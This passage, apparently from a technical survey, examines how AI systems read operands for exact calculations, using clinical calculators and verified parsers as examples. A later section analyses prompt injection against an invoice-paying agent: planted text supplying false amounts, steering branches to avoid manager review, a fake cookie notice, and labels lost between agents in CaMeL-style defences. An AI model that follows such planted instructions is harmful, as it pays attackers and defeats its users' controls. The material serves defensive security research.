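In the detailed error counts, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b read the patient notes. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 only to write the calculators. None of the studies measured operand errors for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the three models that did best in Mohsenvand's arithmetic test. Zhong and colleagues quote a score of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to Python on the same set of medical questions, but that score is based on final answers and doesn't separate misread operands from wrong formulas.

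Krohn-Grimberghe's audit gives a rough upper limit on how often misreading spoils a fairly strong model's answers. Even if misreading caused all 39 errors that Krohn-Grimberghe attributed to GPT-5.2-Thinking or could not explain, it would have spoiled 3.5% of the 1,100 answers, about half the share that Zhong and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. Like the audit's overall score for GPT-5.2-Thinking, this figure assumes that the model would also have solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right. It also excludes misreadings too small to change the grade.

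The *MedCalc-Pro* cases are mostly clean text, without the scanning errors, private abbreviations, spelling mistakes and passages pasted from other documents found in real hospital records. A model that reads these cases well might do considerably worse on hospital records.

A hospital that wants to automate creatinine clearances would need to know how often its model uses the older of two creatinine levels in a note. None of these studies reports that rate, even for a small model. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 notes with two creatinine levels each, and the model would have to choose correctly every time.

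## Where to place the reading of operands

If a designer can't show that a model reads notes well enough, something else can do part of the reading. A deterministic parser, which interprets data by fixed rules, can take the values from a structured record. The model can mark where a value appears in the note, and ordinary code can copy it. The system can also require several readers to agree, or ask a person to confirm each value.

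The table compares these options with the usual arrangement, in which the model writes the digits itself. It assumes a guarantee that covers both the operands and the arithmetic, so the calculator is part of the trusted computing base in every row.

| Placement | How a value reaches the calculator | What joins the trusted computing base | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
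| Model writes the digits | The model generates the value token by token | The model, for every part of the reading | None by itself | Errors in locating, selecting, copying, converting and assigning |
| Parser reads a structured source | Code takes a named field from a record | The parser, the format definition, the rule for choosing a record, and whoever filled it in | Miscopying, and mix-ups of units or parameters if the format fixes both | Wrong entries, and a wrong rule for choosing among records |
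| Model points, code copies | The model names a passage or variable, and code fetches the value | The model's choice and the copying code | Miscopied and invented values | A wrong passage or a wrong parameter |
| Several readers must agree | Code passes a value on only if the readers match | The comparison code, and the assumption that the readers don't share errors | Errors that only one reader makes | Errors that all of them make |
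| A person confirms | A person sees the value and approves it | The person and the display | Errors the person notices | Errors the person overlooks or the display hides |

### When the model writes the digits

In an ordinary tool call, the model writes every operand, and designers usually use a schema to restrict what it may write. Zhong and colleagues give their model a schema for each calculator that lists the required fields, the type of each value, the accepted units and the permitted categories. When they removed the schema and three worked examples from the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 86.73% to 79.18%. Because they removed both together, the schema's own contribution is unknown. A schema also doesn't prevent the model from entering a wrong number in a valid format, such as a creatinine of 1.1 when the correct value is 1.4.

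Under one rule in the prompt, the model returns each measurement with its unit and keeps the note's unit if the calculator accepts it. This moves part of the reading into code. For example, if the note gives creatinine as 124 µmol/L, the model can pass on exactly that, and the calculator converts it.

Another rule hides errors by having the model return "false" for a yes-or-no criterion when the note doesn't mention the condition. The calculator then receives the same input whether the model overlooked an illness or the patient doesn't have it. The missed high cholesterol in the HEART case reached the calculator this way. A third value for "not mentioned" would let the software prompt a doctor, but it would do so often, because notes rarely list every illness a patient doesn't have.

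### Parsers for structured records

Many hospitals keep laboratory results in a database as well as in the notes. If the database has a field for creatinine, a few lines of code can fetch the patient's latest result without relying on the model to read it. The code chooses between 1.1 and 1.4 by a written rule, "take the most recent", which a pharmacist can inspect.

The code must still handle records that don't look as expected. Suppose the laboratory writes "<0.3" for a level too low for its machine to measure. A program that keeps only digits and decimal points turns this into 0.3, a value the laboratory never reported. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, argue against cleaning inputs this way because validity is a property of the whole input, not of individual characters. They recommend a separate component, the recogniser, that only accepts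 or rejects input after checking all of it against an exact definition of the format. The rest of the program receives nothing until this check is finished, a rule they call full recognition before processing.

The opposite is a "shotgun parser", a program that scatters its checks among its other work and uses some of the data before it has checked the rest. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 shows the danger. A client could send a server a short message with a claimed length, which the server did not compare with the actual length. If the message was four bytes long and the claimed length was 65,535, the server sent back 65,535 bytes, most of them from its own memory.

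Bratus and several co-authors belong to a school of computer security called language-theoretic security (LangSec). According to a short LangSec handout, later code should have access only to the structured data from the recogniser, never to the raw input. A function that calculates creatinine clearance would therefore receive age, weight and creatinine level as finished values and could not go back to the text to look for a missing one.

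EverParse generates parsers with a mathematical proof that they follow the format. It works with formats in which each item starts with a tag for its kind and a length. In an invented example, a record consists of the four bytes 1, 2, 0, 140. Tag 1 is defined as creatinine in hundredths of a mg/dL, which fixes both the parameter and the unit. The 2 is the length of the data in bytes, and the bytes 0 and 140 together encode the number 140, so the record means 1.40 mg/dL. If the second byte were 200 and only two bytes followed, the parser would have to reject the record.

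Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019), in *EverParse*, define the properties they prove. Let V be the set of valid messages. A parser p takes any string of bits and returns either a message from V or an error, written ⊥. A serialiser s does the reverse and turns a message into bits. Then:

- p is correct if p(s(m)) = m for every message m in V;
- p is exact if it accepts only strings that s can produce;
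- p is non-malleable if p(x) = p(y) implies that x = y or that p(x) = ⊥, so no message has two accepted forms;
- p is complete if every message in V has at least one accepted form.

They call a parser secure if it is non-malleable and complete. A parser that also accepted 1, 3, 0, 0, 140 as 1.40 mg/dL would be malleable. The malleability wouldn't affect the clearance, but it would matter if the hospital signed its records or identified them by a fingerprint, because someone could change a record's form without changing its content.

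They also describe a fault in the format of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. One of its messages lacks the field that would show which of several layouts follows. The receiver has to infer the layout from context, and an attack exploited this to make software interpret one kind of message as another. A database column that contains "124" without a unit has a similar defect, which no parser can repair.

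The proof reduces what a user of EverParse has to trust. Its component QuackyDucky translates the format description into a formal specification and matching code, and F*, a programming language that can check proofs, verifies the code against the specification. A mistake in the generated code would make this check fail, so QuackyDucky is outside the trusted computing base. F*, the translator from F* to C and the C compiler remain inside. The specification does too, because a parser can correctly implement a wrong description. For example, if the hospital's description wrongly defined tag 1 as tenths of a mg/dL, the verified parser would return 14.0 every time. *3DGen* (2024), which uses AI to write such descriptions, notes that they are "still subject to audit".

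Medical records are more like nested documents than network packets. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner et al., 2025) extends the method to CBOR, a compact format for data structured like JSON, the text format most tool calls use. Its tool, EverCDDL, proves that a schema is unambiguous before generating a parser for it. Microsoft already uses earlier verified parsers of this family in its operating system and cloud services.

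Verified parsers can also carry out simple checks. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) uses EverParse to decide which requests a server should accept. The paper examines several serious flaws in commercial security products and finds that the products misinterpreted requests, for example because two layers of the same product disagreed about a web address. It calls these "errors of reading, not errors of deciding". The program it describes puts the request, the user's permissions and the access rules into a 75-byte block, and the verified parser accepts the block exactly when the rules allow the request. One condition is that the user has sent fewer than 50 requests in the current period. A limit on a creatinine level has the same form, so a designer could probably build range checks into the parser.

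A parser verified in this way doesn't help if it runs after the model. If a model turns the note into a record and a verified parser then checks the record, the parser guarantees only that the record has the right form. It would still accept a record with the older creatinine level. The source therefore has to be structured before the model processes it.

A parser of this kind can't read the doctor's note itself either, because a doctor's prose has no agreed definition of a valid input. Even with such a definition, LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* warns that there may be no algorithm that can recognise all valid inputs in a complex language, in which case more checking code or testing won't make the program secure.

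### Pointing instead of copying

For free text, the model can find the operands and leave code to copy them. Neural solvers for school word problems used this method years before tool calls became common. *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems* (Wang, Liu and Shi, 2017) trained a network to translate a problem into an equation template with slots in place of the numbers. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Double-Decoder Transformer* (2019), software replaces each number with a symbol before the network receives the problem. The network writes an equation with these symbols, and the software puts the numbers back when it solves the equation.

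The patient's note would become "N1-year-old man, N2 cm, N3 kg, creatinine N4 mg/dL", and the network would write

(140 − N1) × N3 / (72 × N4).

The model could not turn 87 into 78, because it never handles the digits. It could still swap N1 and N3, or write N5 when the note contains only four numbers. Software can easily detect the N5 but not the swap.

The software must first find the numbers, which is harder than it looks. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems with Transformers and Preprocessing of Problem Text* (2021) describes a program that also recognises words such as "forty-two" and "dozen". The 2019 work reports that in the training data, "3 1/3" in a problem could appear as 3.33 or 10/3 in the equation. Equal numbers were also a problem, because the value alone doesn't show which one the equation uses. If a patient is aged 87 and weighs 87 kg, writing "87" in the age field would be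 ambiguous in the same way, but writing N1 would not.

A network that receives only N4 in place of the value can't detect that 124 would be an absurd creatinine level in mg/dL. It also can't compare the patient's actual and ideal weight, so the rule that depends on that comparison has to be part of the code.

Current systems can refer to values without hiding them. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes software that stores the user's entire prompt as a variable in a programming session. The model first receives only the prompt's length, a short extract from its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that works on the variable, so the text doesn't have to pass through the model. This design is mainly meant for very long prompts, but code that extracts a value from the variable also copies it exactly.

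*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) includes a simpler version, in which the model searches and slices the text in an ordinary Python session. The instructions also let the model print any amount of the text. If it prints the note, finds the weight and types "weight = 48" on its next line, it is writing the digits itself again. Keeping the note in a variable makes exact copying possible, but to enforce it, the designer has to make the calculator accept only references to the source, not typed numbers.

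References can introduce their own errors. Take the note "87-year-old man, 163 cm, 48 kg, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL". In Python, which counts from zero, the creatinine level occupies positions 43 to 45. A model that ends the passage one position early selects "1.", which Python accepts as the number 1. The calculated clearance is then 35.33 mL/min instead of 25.24. Code can prevent this by rejecting passages that begin or end in the middle of a number, or by labelling every number in advance so that the model only chooses a label.

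A reference also records provenance, meaning where a value came from and what has happened to it since. Anyone who doubts a clearance can check the passage each operand came from. But the model still chooses the passage. If it points to last month's creatinine level, the code will accurately copy the outdated value, 1.1.

### Why readers that agree can both be wrong

A system can have two models read the same note and run the calculator only if the values they read match. This makes it fail-secure against a single faulty reader, because a wrong value gets through only if both readers make the same error.

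How often this happens depends on how the errors are related. Suppose each reader is wrong in 2% of notes. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

of notes, or 4 in 10,000. Even some of those 4 would be caught, because the readers might be wrong in different ways. Now suppose half of each reader's errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads both in the same way. Both are then wrong in at least 1% of notes, or 100 in 10,000. The second reader has removed half of the silent errors, not 98% of them.

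A third reader barely helps with shared errors, since it would misread the same sentence. An engineer who watched only the disagreements could also mistake the less reliable pair for the better one. Independent readers with these error rates would disagree in about 3.9% of notes, if they rarely give different wrong values for the same note, while the readers with shared errors would disagree in only about 2%.

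There is some evidence that separate runs of the same language model make the same errors. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, several runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to agree on each corrected answer, yet physicians did not accept about a quarter of the answers they recomputed. These cases were unusually hard, and some of the errors may have been in the formula rather than the operands.

Readers that work differently should share fewer errors. A model and a database query are unlikely to make the same mistake about a weight, unless the hospital's records already contain the mistake and someone has pasted it into the note. Two runs of the same model are the easiest pair to set up and probably the least independent. A designer who wants to rely on a pair has to test both readers on the same notes and count how often they give the same wrong value, because their separate error rates don't show this.

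The system must also use the value it compared. LangSec describes cases in which two components interpreted the same data differently. In one, Android phones checked an app's signature with one program and unpacked the app with another, and the two programs could find different contents in the same package. Similarly, two readers could agree that the creatinine level was "1,4", as a German laboratory would write it, and a third program could then remove the comma and pass 14 to the calculator.

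### Confirmation by a person

A doctor or nurse who knows the patient can catch errors that software can't, because they may remember that he is very thin or that his kidney function has worsened since last month. That person then belongs to the trusted computing base, as the human operator does in Agent libOS, and so does the code that displays the values.

How well a person can check a value the model has read depends heavily on the display. If it shows only "creatinine 1.1 mg/dL", the person has to look in the note or rely on memory. If it also shows the sentence the model took the value from, the person can compare the two quickly, but may miss a newer result further down the note. For a value that changes over time, the display should list every result in the note with its date.

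Confirmation works best when it's rare. Someone who has approved 98 correct values in a row may well approve the next two without looking, even if they're wrong. For a calculator with four numbers, checking each one against the note also takes almost as long as typing them in, so having a model read them saves little time. It makes more sense to ask a person only about missing values and values that fail another check. *MedCalc-Pro* leaves asking the doctor such questions to future work, since its benchmark tests only single requests with no chance for follow-up questions.

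### Checks on a single operand

Ordinary code can test an operand, whatever its source, before the calculation runs. A type check confirms that the value is a number or one of the permitted categories. A unit check confirms that the calculator accepts the stated unit. A range check compares the value with preset limits (here, invented ones of 18 to 110 years, 30 to 250 kg and 0.2 to 20 mg/dL). A literal match searches the note for the number exactly as written.

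The next table applies these checks to the five invented misreadings of the patient's note. It assumes that the model reports each number with the unit the calculator expects, and that the wrong numbers don't appear elsewhere in the note.

| Misreading | Type | Unit | Range | Literal match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight of 59.6 kg in place of 48 kg | passes | passes | passes | **caught** |
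| Earlier creatinine level, 1.1 mg/dL | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Age of 78 in place of 87 | passes | passes | passes | **caught** |
| 124 µmol/L reported as 124 mg/dL | passes | passes | **caught** | passes |
| Age of 48 and weight of 87 kg, swapped | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The literal match catches the 78 because that number isn't in the note. It misses the 124, which is in the note, but the range check catches it because no living patient has a creatinine level of 124 mg/dL. The older creatinine level of 1.1 is in the note and plausible, so it passes every check.

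Matching the number together with its unit is stricter. Neither "124 mg/dL" nor an age of 48 years appears in the note, so this version also catches the unit error and the swap. It needs extra code to recognise that "87-year-old" means 87 years. The older creatinine level still passes, and only a rule about dates would stop it.

A literal match can accept wrong values and reject correct ones. In a long note, 78 could also be the patient's pulse, and the wrong age would pass. Searching only the passage the model cites makes such coincidences much rarer. The check rejects a correct age if the note says "eighty-seven" or gives only a date of birth. It also rejects a creatinine level that the model has correctly converted from 124 µmol/L to 1.403 mg/dL, so the match has to come before the conversion.

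*MedCalc-Pro* measures the effect of such checks. Its system tests whether all parameters are present, then checks their types, categories and units, and finally reviews whether they agree with the note and make medical sense. If a value fails, the system extracts it again. On the 62 cases in which one calculator needs the result of another, removing these checks and the review lowered the share of correctly extracted parameters from 88.48% to 68.78%. The share of correct final scores fell from 75.80% to 64.50%, a difference of only seven cases. In the much larger group with several calculators per patient, the share of correct scores fell from 59.53% to 53.36%.

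The experiment removed all the checks at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. The final review may account for much of the benefit, and it probably needs a language model, since no fixed rule could judge whether a value makes medical sense. Even with all the checks switched on, 468 wrong values and 75 wrong unit conversions remained in the single-calculator group.

### Evidence for each parameter in LabFactory

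A recent design combines several of these ideas. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABFACTORY*, had Claude Opus 5 build complete systems for scientific tasks, including a clinical calculator that covers 55 formulas and scores. The build took about 12 hours. The finished system works as follows:

1. A language model, again Claude Opus 5, identifies the required calculation from a card that describes it.
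2. The model extracts each parameter from the note together with the evidence that supports it.
3. It calls the calculator, which applies fixed rules for units, arithmetic and rounding.
4. The calculator returns the parameters it used and a derivation of the result. If a unit or value looks inconsistent, the system flags it and the model extracts it again.

The system also has tools that search the note and audit individual criteria, and a deterministic extraction program as a fallback. The builder tested the calculators separately with reference parameters, then tested the whole system with different wordings, field orders and unit spellings.

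Attaching evidence makes a misreading easier to find. If the model reports a current creatinine level of 1.1 and cites "creatinine last month 1.1 mg/dL", anyone who reads the citation will see that the value is from last month. But the citation would pass simple checks, because it is genuine, the unit is right and the value is plausible. The evidence helps only if a person or a program checks the date.

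Asking the model to try again can turn an obvious error into a hidden one. Suppose a plausibility check rejects 124 mg/dL and the model answers with 1.24 instead of converting the unit. That value is in range, and the resulting clearance of 28.49 mL/min looks reasonable. A literal match on the new value would catch the error, so the system should repeat every check after every attempt.

On 1,100 notes, a judge model accepted 94.45% of the system's answers, while 87.55% matched the reference answer character for character. If the judge was right, misreading caused at most 61 wrong answers, and probably fewer, since some of those errors must have had other causes. This is one of the few results for a recent leading model as the reader. However, Wu and colleagues report only systems that beat a preset score, which was 85% here, and they built each system once. They did not test the clinical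 calculator without the evidence or the checks, so how much either contributed is unknown.

### Should the guarantee cover the reader?

If a hospital promises that a clearance value is correct for the patient, and not just for the inputs received, its trusted computing base has to include the component that reads the operands.

The main argument for the wider promise is that misreadings raise no error. If a parser reads the operands from a database, most failures become refusals, and the rest can be traced to an entry or a rule that someone can correct.

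The usual objection is that adding databases, queries, format descriptions and the tools that generate the parser to the trusted computing base makes it harder to check. Proofs can also take a great deal of work. According to Iammongkol and colleagues, the seL4 operating system kernel has 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Their own parser needed far less work, because the tools generated about 4,000 lines of verified C from a 245-line description and automated the proofs. They still list nine assumptions about the tools and the code around the parser, plus three about the operating system.

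This objection is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who acts on the number already relies on whatever read the note. Replacing a model with a parser shrinks the set of components the answer depends on, or at least makes that set much easier to examine.

A more serious drawback is that the system can handle fewer kinds of input. Bratus and colleagues believe that only the simplest formats allow real assurance, and Iammongkol and colleagues had to give up rules with wildcards, such as one that covers every address beginning with the same words. A hospital would face a similar problem with a score that depends on how suspicious a patient's history sounds. No database has a reliable field for that, and if the hospital creates one, a doctor has to fill it in. The parser then reads the entry perfectly, but the doctor still has to make the judgement and may mistype it. Iammongkol and colleagues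 accept a similar limit, since their proof assumes that the login system has given each user the right permissions.

Staff may also work around a system that is too strict about its inputs. If the software will not calculate without a weight measured today, someone in a hurry may enter last week's weight as today's, and the record will then contain an error that no parser can detect.

The hospital can use different placements for different operands. Age, sex and creatinine can come from the database, as can height and weight if the staff keep them up to date. For a risk score, the model can point to the passages that mention each condition, and a doctor can confirm the doubtful ones. For the 87-year-old's creatinine clearance, the model would then only have to recognise which calculation the doctor wants, without reading any numbers.

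## Operands taken from hostile text

Unlike a doctor writing a patient note, who wants the computed clearance to be correct, someone sending an invoice may want the total to be wrong. When an attacker writes part of the source, error rates measured on honest text lose most of their value, because the attacker can search for wording that the model misreads and then use it every time. A model that misreads 2% of honest invoices could misread nearly all of an attacker's. For the same reason, Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

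Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a language model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker needs no access to the model and can plant the text in an email, a web page or an invoice. Software puts markers between the user's request and a retrieved document, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model processes everything as one sequence, so a document can imitate a request. Training has not solved the problem. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack-testing system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

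### Two attacks on an invoice total

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to add up the items on a supplier's invoice and pay the total if it is at most $2,000. If the total is higher, a manager should decide. The items cost $180, $220 and $100, so the total is $500.

An attacker can try to change which calculation the system performs. Planted text might get the model to add a surcharge, skip the comparison with $2,000 or make a second payment.

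The attacker can also leave the calculation unchanged and supply a false value. If the third item reaches the calculator as $1,000, an exact program returns $180 + $220 + $1,000 = $1,400, which is below the limit, so the firm pays $900 too much.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, make nearly the same distinction, between injections that add, remove or reorder actions and those that change only the data passed to a tool or the content of the reply. In one of their examples, the user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and planted text makes the model report $50. Checking the names and order of the tool calls can't catch this, because the calls are the ones the user wanted.

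An attacker can supply a false value without prompt injection by printing $1,000 on the invoice for an item worth $100. The model reads the invoice correctly, and the number passes a check for a literal match with the invoice text.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

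The dual LLM pattern protects the plan but not the data. In an example from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model, which reads them, return the attacker's address instead. Every step would still run as planned, but the document would go to the attacker.

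Debenedetti and colleagues therefore built CaMeL (2025), which adds an interpreter that tracks where each value came from. For the invoice, the privileged model would write a program like this:

amounts = ask_quarantined_model("price of each item", invoice)
total = sum(amounts)
if total <= 2000: pay(supplier_account, total)
else: ask_manager(total)

The account number comes from the firm's own records. The interpreter then works through the program:

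1. It passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which must return a list of amounts in a fixed format.
2. It stores the amounts with tags, called capabilities, that record their source and who may read them.
3. It adds the amounts and gives the total the same tags.
4. Before it pays, it runs a rule for the payment tool, a short function that looks at the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

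### What the separation guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the guarantee of control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values returned along the way. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted values can select a branch already in the plan but can't add one.

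So whatever the invoice contains, the system will extract amounts, add them, compare the total with $2,000, and then either pay this supplier once or ask the manager. The trusted computing base for this guarantee is fairly small, mainly the interpreter and the code that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. The guarantee doesn't require either model to be reliable. The planner might leave out the $2,000 limit, but the invoice can't cause that mistake.

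The guarantee doesn't cover the amount. If the quarantined model returns $1,000 for the third item, the interpreter correctly adds it to get a total of $1,400. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) states that separating the models secures the control flow but not the data flow. If the firm wants a guarantee that it pays only what it owes, the trusted computing base must include the quarantined model and whoever wrote the invoice.

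An attacker can also use false values to steer the program into a branch that suits them. Keeping the inflated total under $2,000, for example, ensures that no manager looks at it. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on agents that operate a web browser. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice got the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues then tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion, but attacks got past both checks. Agreement between two readers is weaker evidence when the text is hostile, because an attacker can design a document to mislead both.

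Some requests also let the untrusted text determine the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test in which a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the payment rules switched off, the planner twice wrote a program that carried out whatever tool calls the file listed, and the attack succeeded.

### Integrity labels

The usual defence against false values is to label every value by how far the system trusts its origin, an idea from 1970s work on information flow. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that handle several requests in a row, summarises the principle as not letting low-integrity data influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. The simplest scheme labels values as trusted or untrusted, and treats the result of a calculation as untrusted if any input is untrusted.

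Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL with a scheme of four levels, from most to least trusted: trusted constants, the user's input, output from outside tools, and output from the quarantined model. A calculated value gets the lowest level among its inputs. One of their rules covers payments:

send_money → not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

The rule must hold at every step of every path through the program. CaMeLoT checks it before the program runs, using only the program's text. In the invoice example, it would find that the total depends on the quarantined model and reject the program before anyone opened the invoice.

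This stops both the false payment and the correct one, because $100 and $1,000 have identical integrity labels. An integrity label records which sources influenced a value, not whether the value is true.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped which part of a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. If the quarantined model reads the invoice together with the firm's own purchase order, the amounts from the purchase order become untrusted too. Ordinary code should therefore fetch those amounts separately.

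Some systems infer a value's origin afterwards by matching. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), an argument that exactly matches an earlier user input gets the user's label, and an argument that grants authority gets a low label if its origin is ambiguous. *Agent-Sentry* treats a value with an unknown source as hostile. Coincidence can defeat exact matching. The employee's request contains the number 2,000, so if the software counts that as a user input, a planted total of exactly $2,000 could pass as trusted and would also be within the limit. An interpreter that tracks each value from line to line avoids this problem.

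A program can let an untrusted value through by endorsing it, which means deliberately relabelling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command so a reviewer can find every place it happens. Endorsement is safest when the value can take only a few forms. If a model sorts emails into eight categories, endorsing the category gives an attacker at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. An amount in whole cents up to $2,000 has about 200,000 possible values, or 17.6 bits, and the attacker needs only one of them.

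### Test results and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants attacks in the data. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on its 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, their own agent, which always enforces labels but lets the planner endorse values. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
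|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The attack counts for CaMeL include only completed runs. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but the drop from 32 to 18 is what one would expect from rules that refuse both legitimate and fraudulent payments.

CaMeL stopped almost every attack even with its rules turned off. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed a tool call or file access that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to defeat them. A high score on the whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence of protection against false values.

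Both attacks that succeeded against Randori used a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is the clearest example of a planted amount, and Garby and colleagues think information-flow defences can't stop it without blocking every such payment. Randori blocked the attack when run without endorsement, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks (30 instead of 36 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus). Garby and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues place it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

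*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on the full benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59. The adapter used to connect CaMeL to the benchmark may have caused some of its failures. Both sets of figures come from developers of competing systems, who had little reason to tune CaMeL's rules. Still, in both sets, strong protection came with a large loss of usefulness.

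Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on agents that operate a computer. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected system solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Stronger planners did better, so newer models may narrow the gap.

Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as saying that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of approving actions.

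### Labels lost between components

A label protects a value only while the software keeps the two together. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into text. An amount placed in a sentence such as "The total is $1,400" could lose its label this way. Garby's team proved in Lean that their own interpreter's labels follow secret data correctly, even when a program endorses values.

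The same thing can happen between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one that read a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary, which contained planted text from the database, into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as trusted and also emailed the data to an outside address.

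Multi-CaMeL is a defense that sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In the benchmark from the paper that proposed it, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% matters because an attacker who knows about the remaining gap would aim for it. A firm that has one agent read invoices and another do the sums should pass the amounts as data, never as part of a written request.

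### Authenticating the source

Labels are only as reliable as the decision about which sources to trust. A digital signature helps with part of that decision. The supplier's software computes a fingerprint of the invoice and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the invoice came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) sign tool calls in *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution*. Their software puts each request and a timestamp into a fixed format, checks it against rules, signs its hash and records it in a log that makes later changes detectable. They assume an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages but can't forge signatures or steal keys. The rules cover valid fields, access rights and structure, so the software would sign a well-formed request to add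 $1,000 as readily as one to add $100.

A signature on an invoice protects against an outsider changing $100 to $1,000 in transit, but not against a supplier who overcharges or an intruder on the supplier's computer. Chang and colleagues warn that a trusted source can still carry harmful content, such as a malicious email from inside the organisation. They also describe an assistant that stored a planted instruction in its long-term memory and could later retrieve it as trusted guidance.

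If the signed invoice is also a structured file, a parser can read the amounts. Planted instructions then have no effect on the reading, because no model reads the invoice.

To guard against a dishonest supplier, the firm needs a source that the supplier doesn't control, such as its own purchase order, which lists the third item at $100. Ordinary code can compare the invoice with the order and, if they match, pay $500, taking the amount from the order. The amount is then trusted, so the CaMeLoT rule on tainted amounts allows the payment. The invoice still influences whether the firm pays, but endorsing a single yes-or-no decision is much less risky than endorsing an amount. The method works only if the firm knows the amount in advance, which it doesn't for an electricity bill based on the supplier's own meter reading.

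## Choosing the calculation, making the call and reporting the result

A doctor can receive a wrong clearance even if every operand is right. The model may choose the wrong formula, answer without running the program, or garble the program's result in its reply.

### Why no program can check a formula against an intention

Formalisation means turning a question in ordinary language into a definite formula, program or logical statement. If a doctor asks "How well are his kidneys working?", the model has to choose a formula, such as Cockcroft-Gault, and decide which body weight to put into it.

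Software can check a formula for many faults, such as a missing variable or mismatched units, but it can't check whether the formula is the one the doctor meant. It can only compare the formula with another exact statement. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, can often compare two formulas by looking for a patient for whom they give different results. If it proves that no such patient exists, the formulas are equivalent. But someone must first write down exactly what the doctor meant, and that second statement can be wrong too.

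The second statement doesn't have to be complete. A test case, with inputs and an expected result, is a formal statement about a single patient. The 87-year-old would be a poor test of the rule about weight because he weighs less than his ideal weight, so a program that always used the actual weight would also return 25.24 mL/min and pass. If he weighed 80 kg, that program would return 42.06 mL/min, whereas the correct rule uses an adjusted weight of 67.76 kg and gives 35.63 mL/min.

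Every remedy has to get a second formal statement from somewhere, and how much it proves depends largely on the source.

### Translating the formula back into English

In back-translation, a language model produces the second statement. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and used a solver to check whether the two formulas were equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. On the first attempt, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

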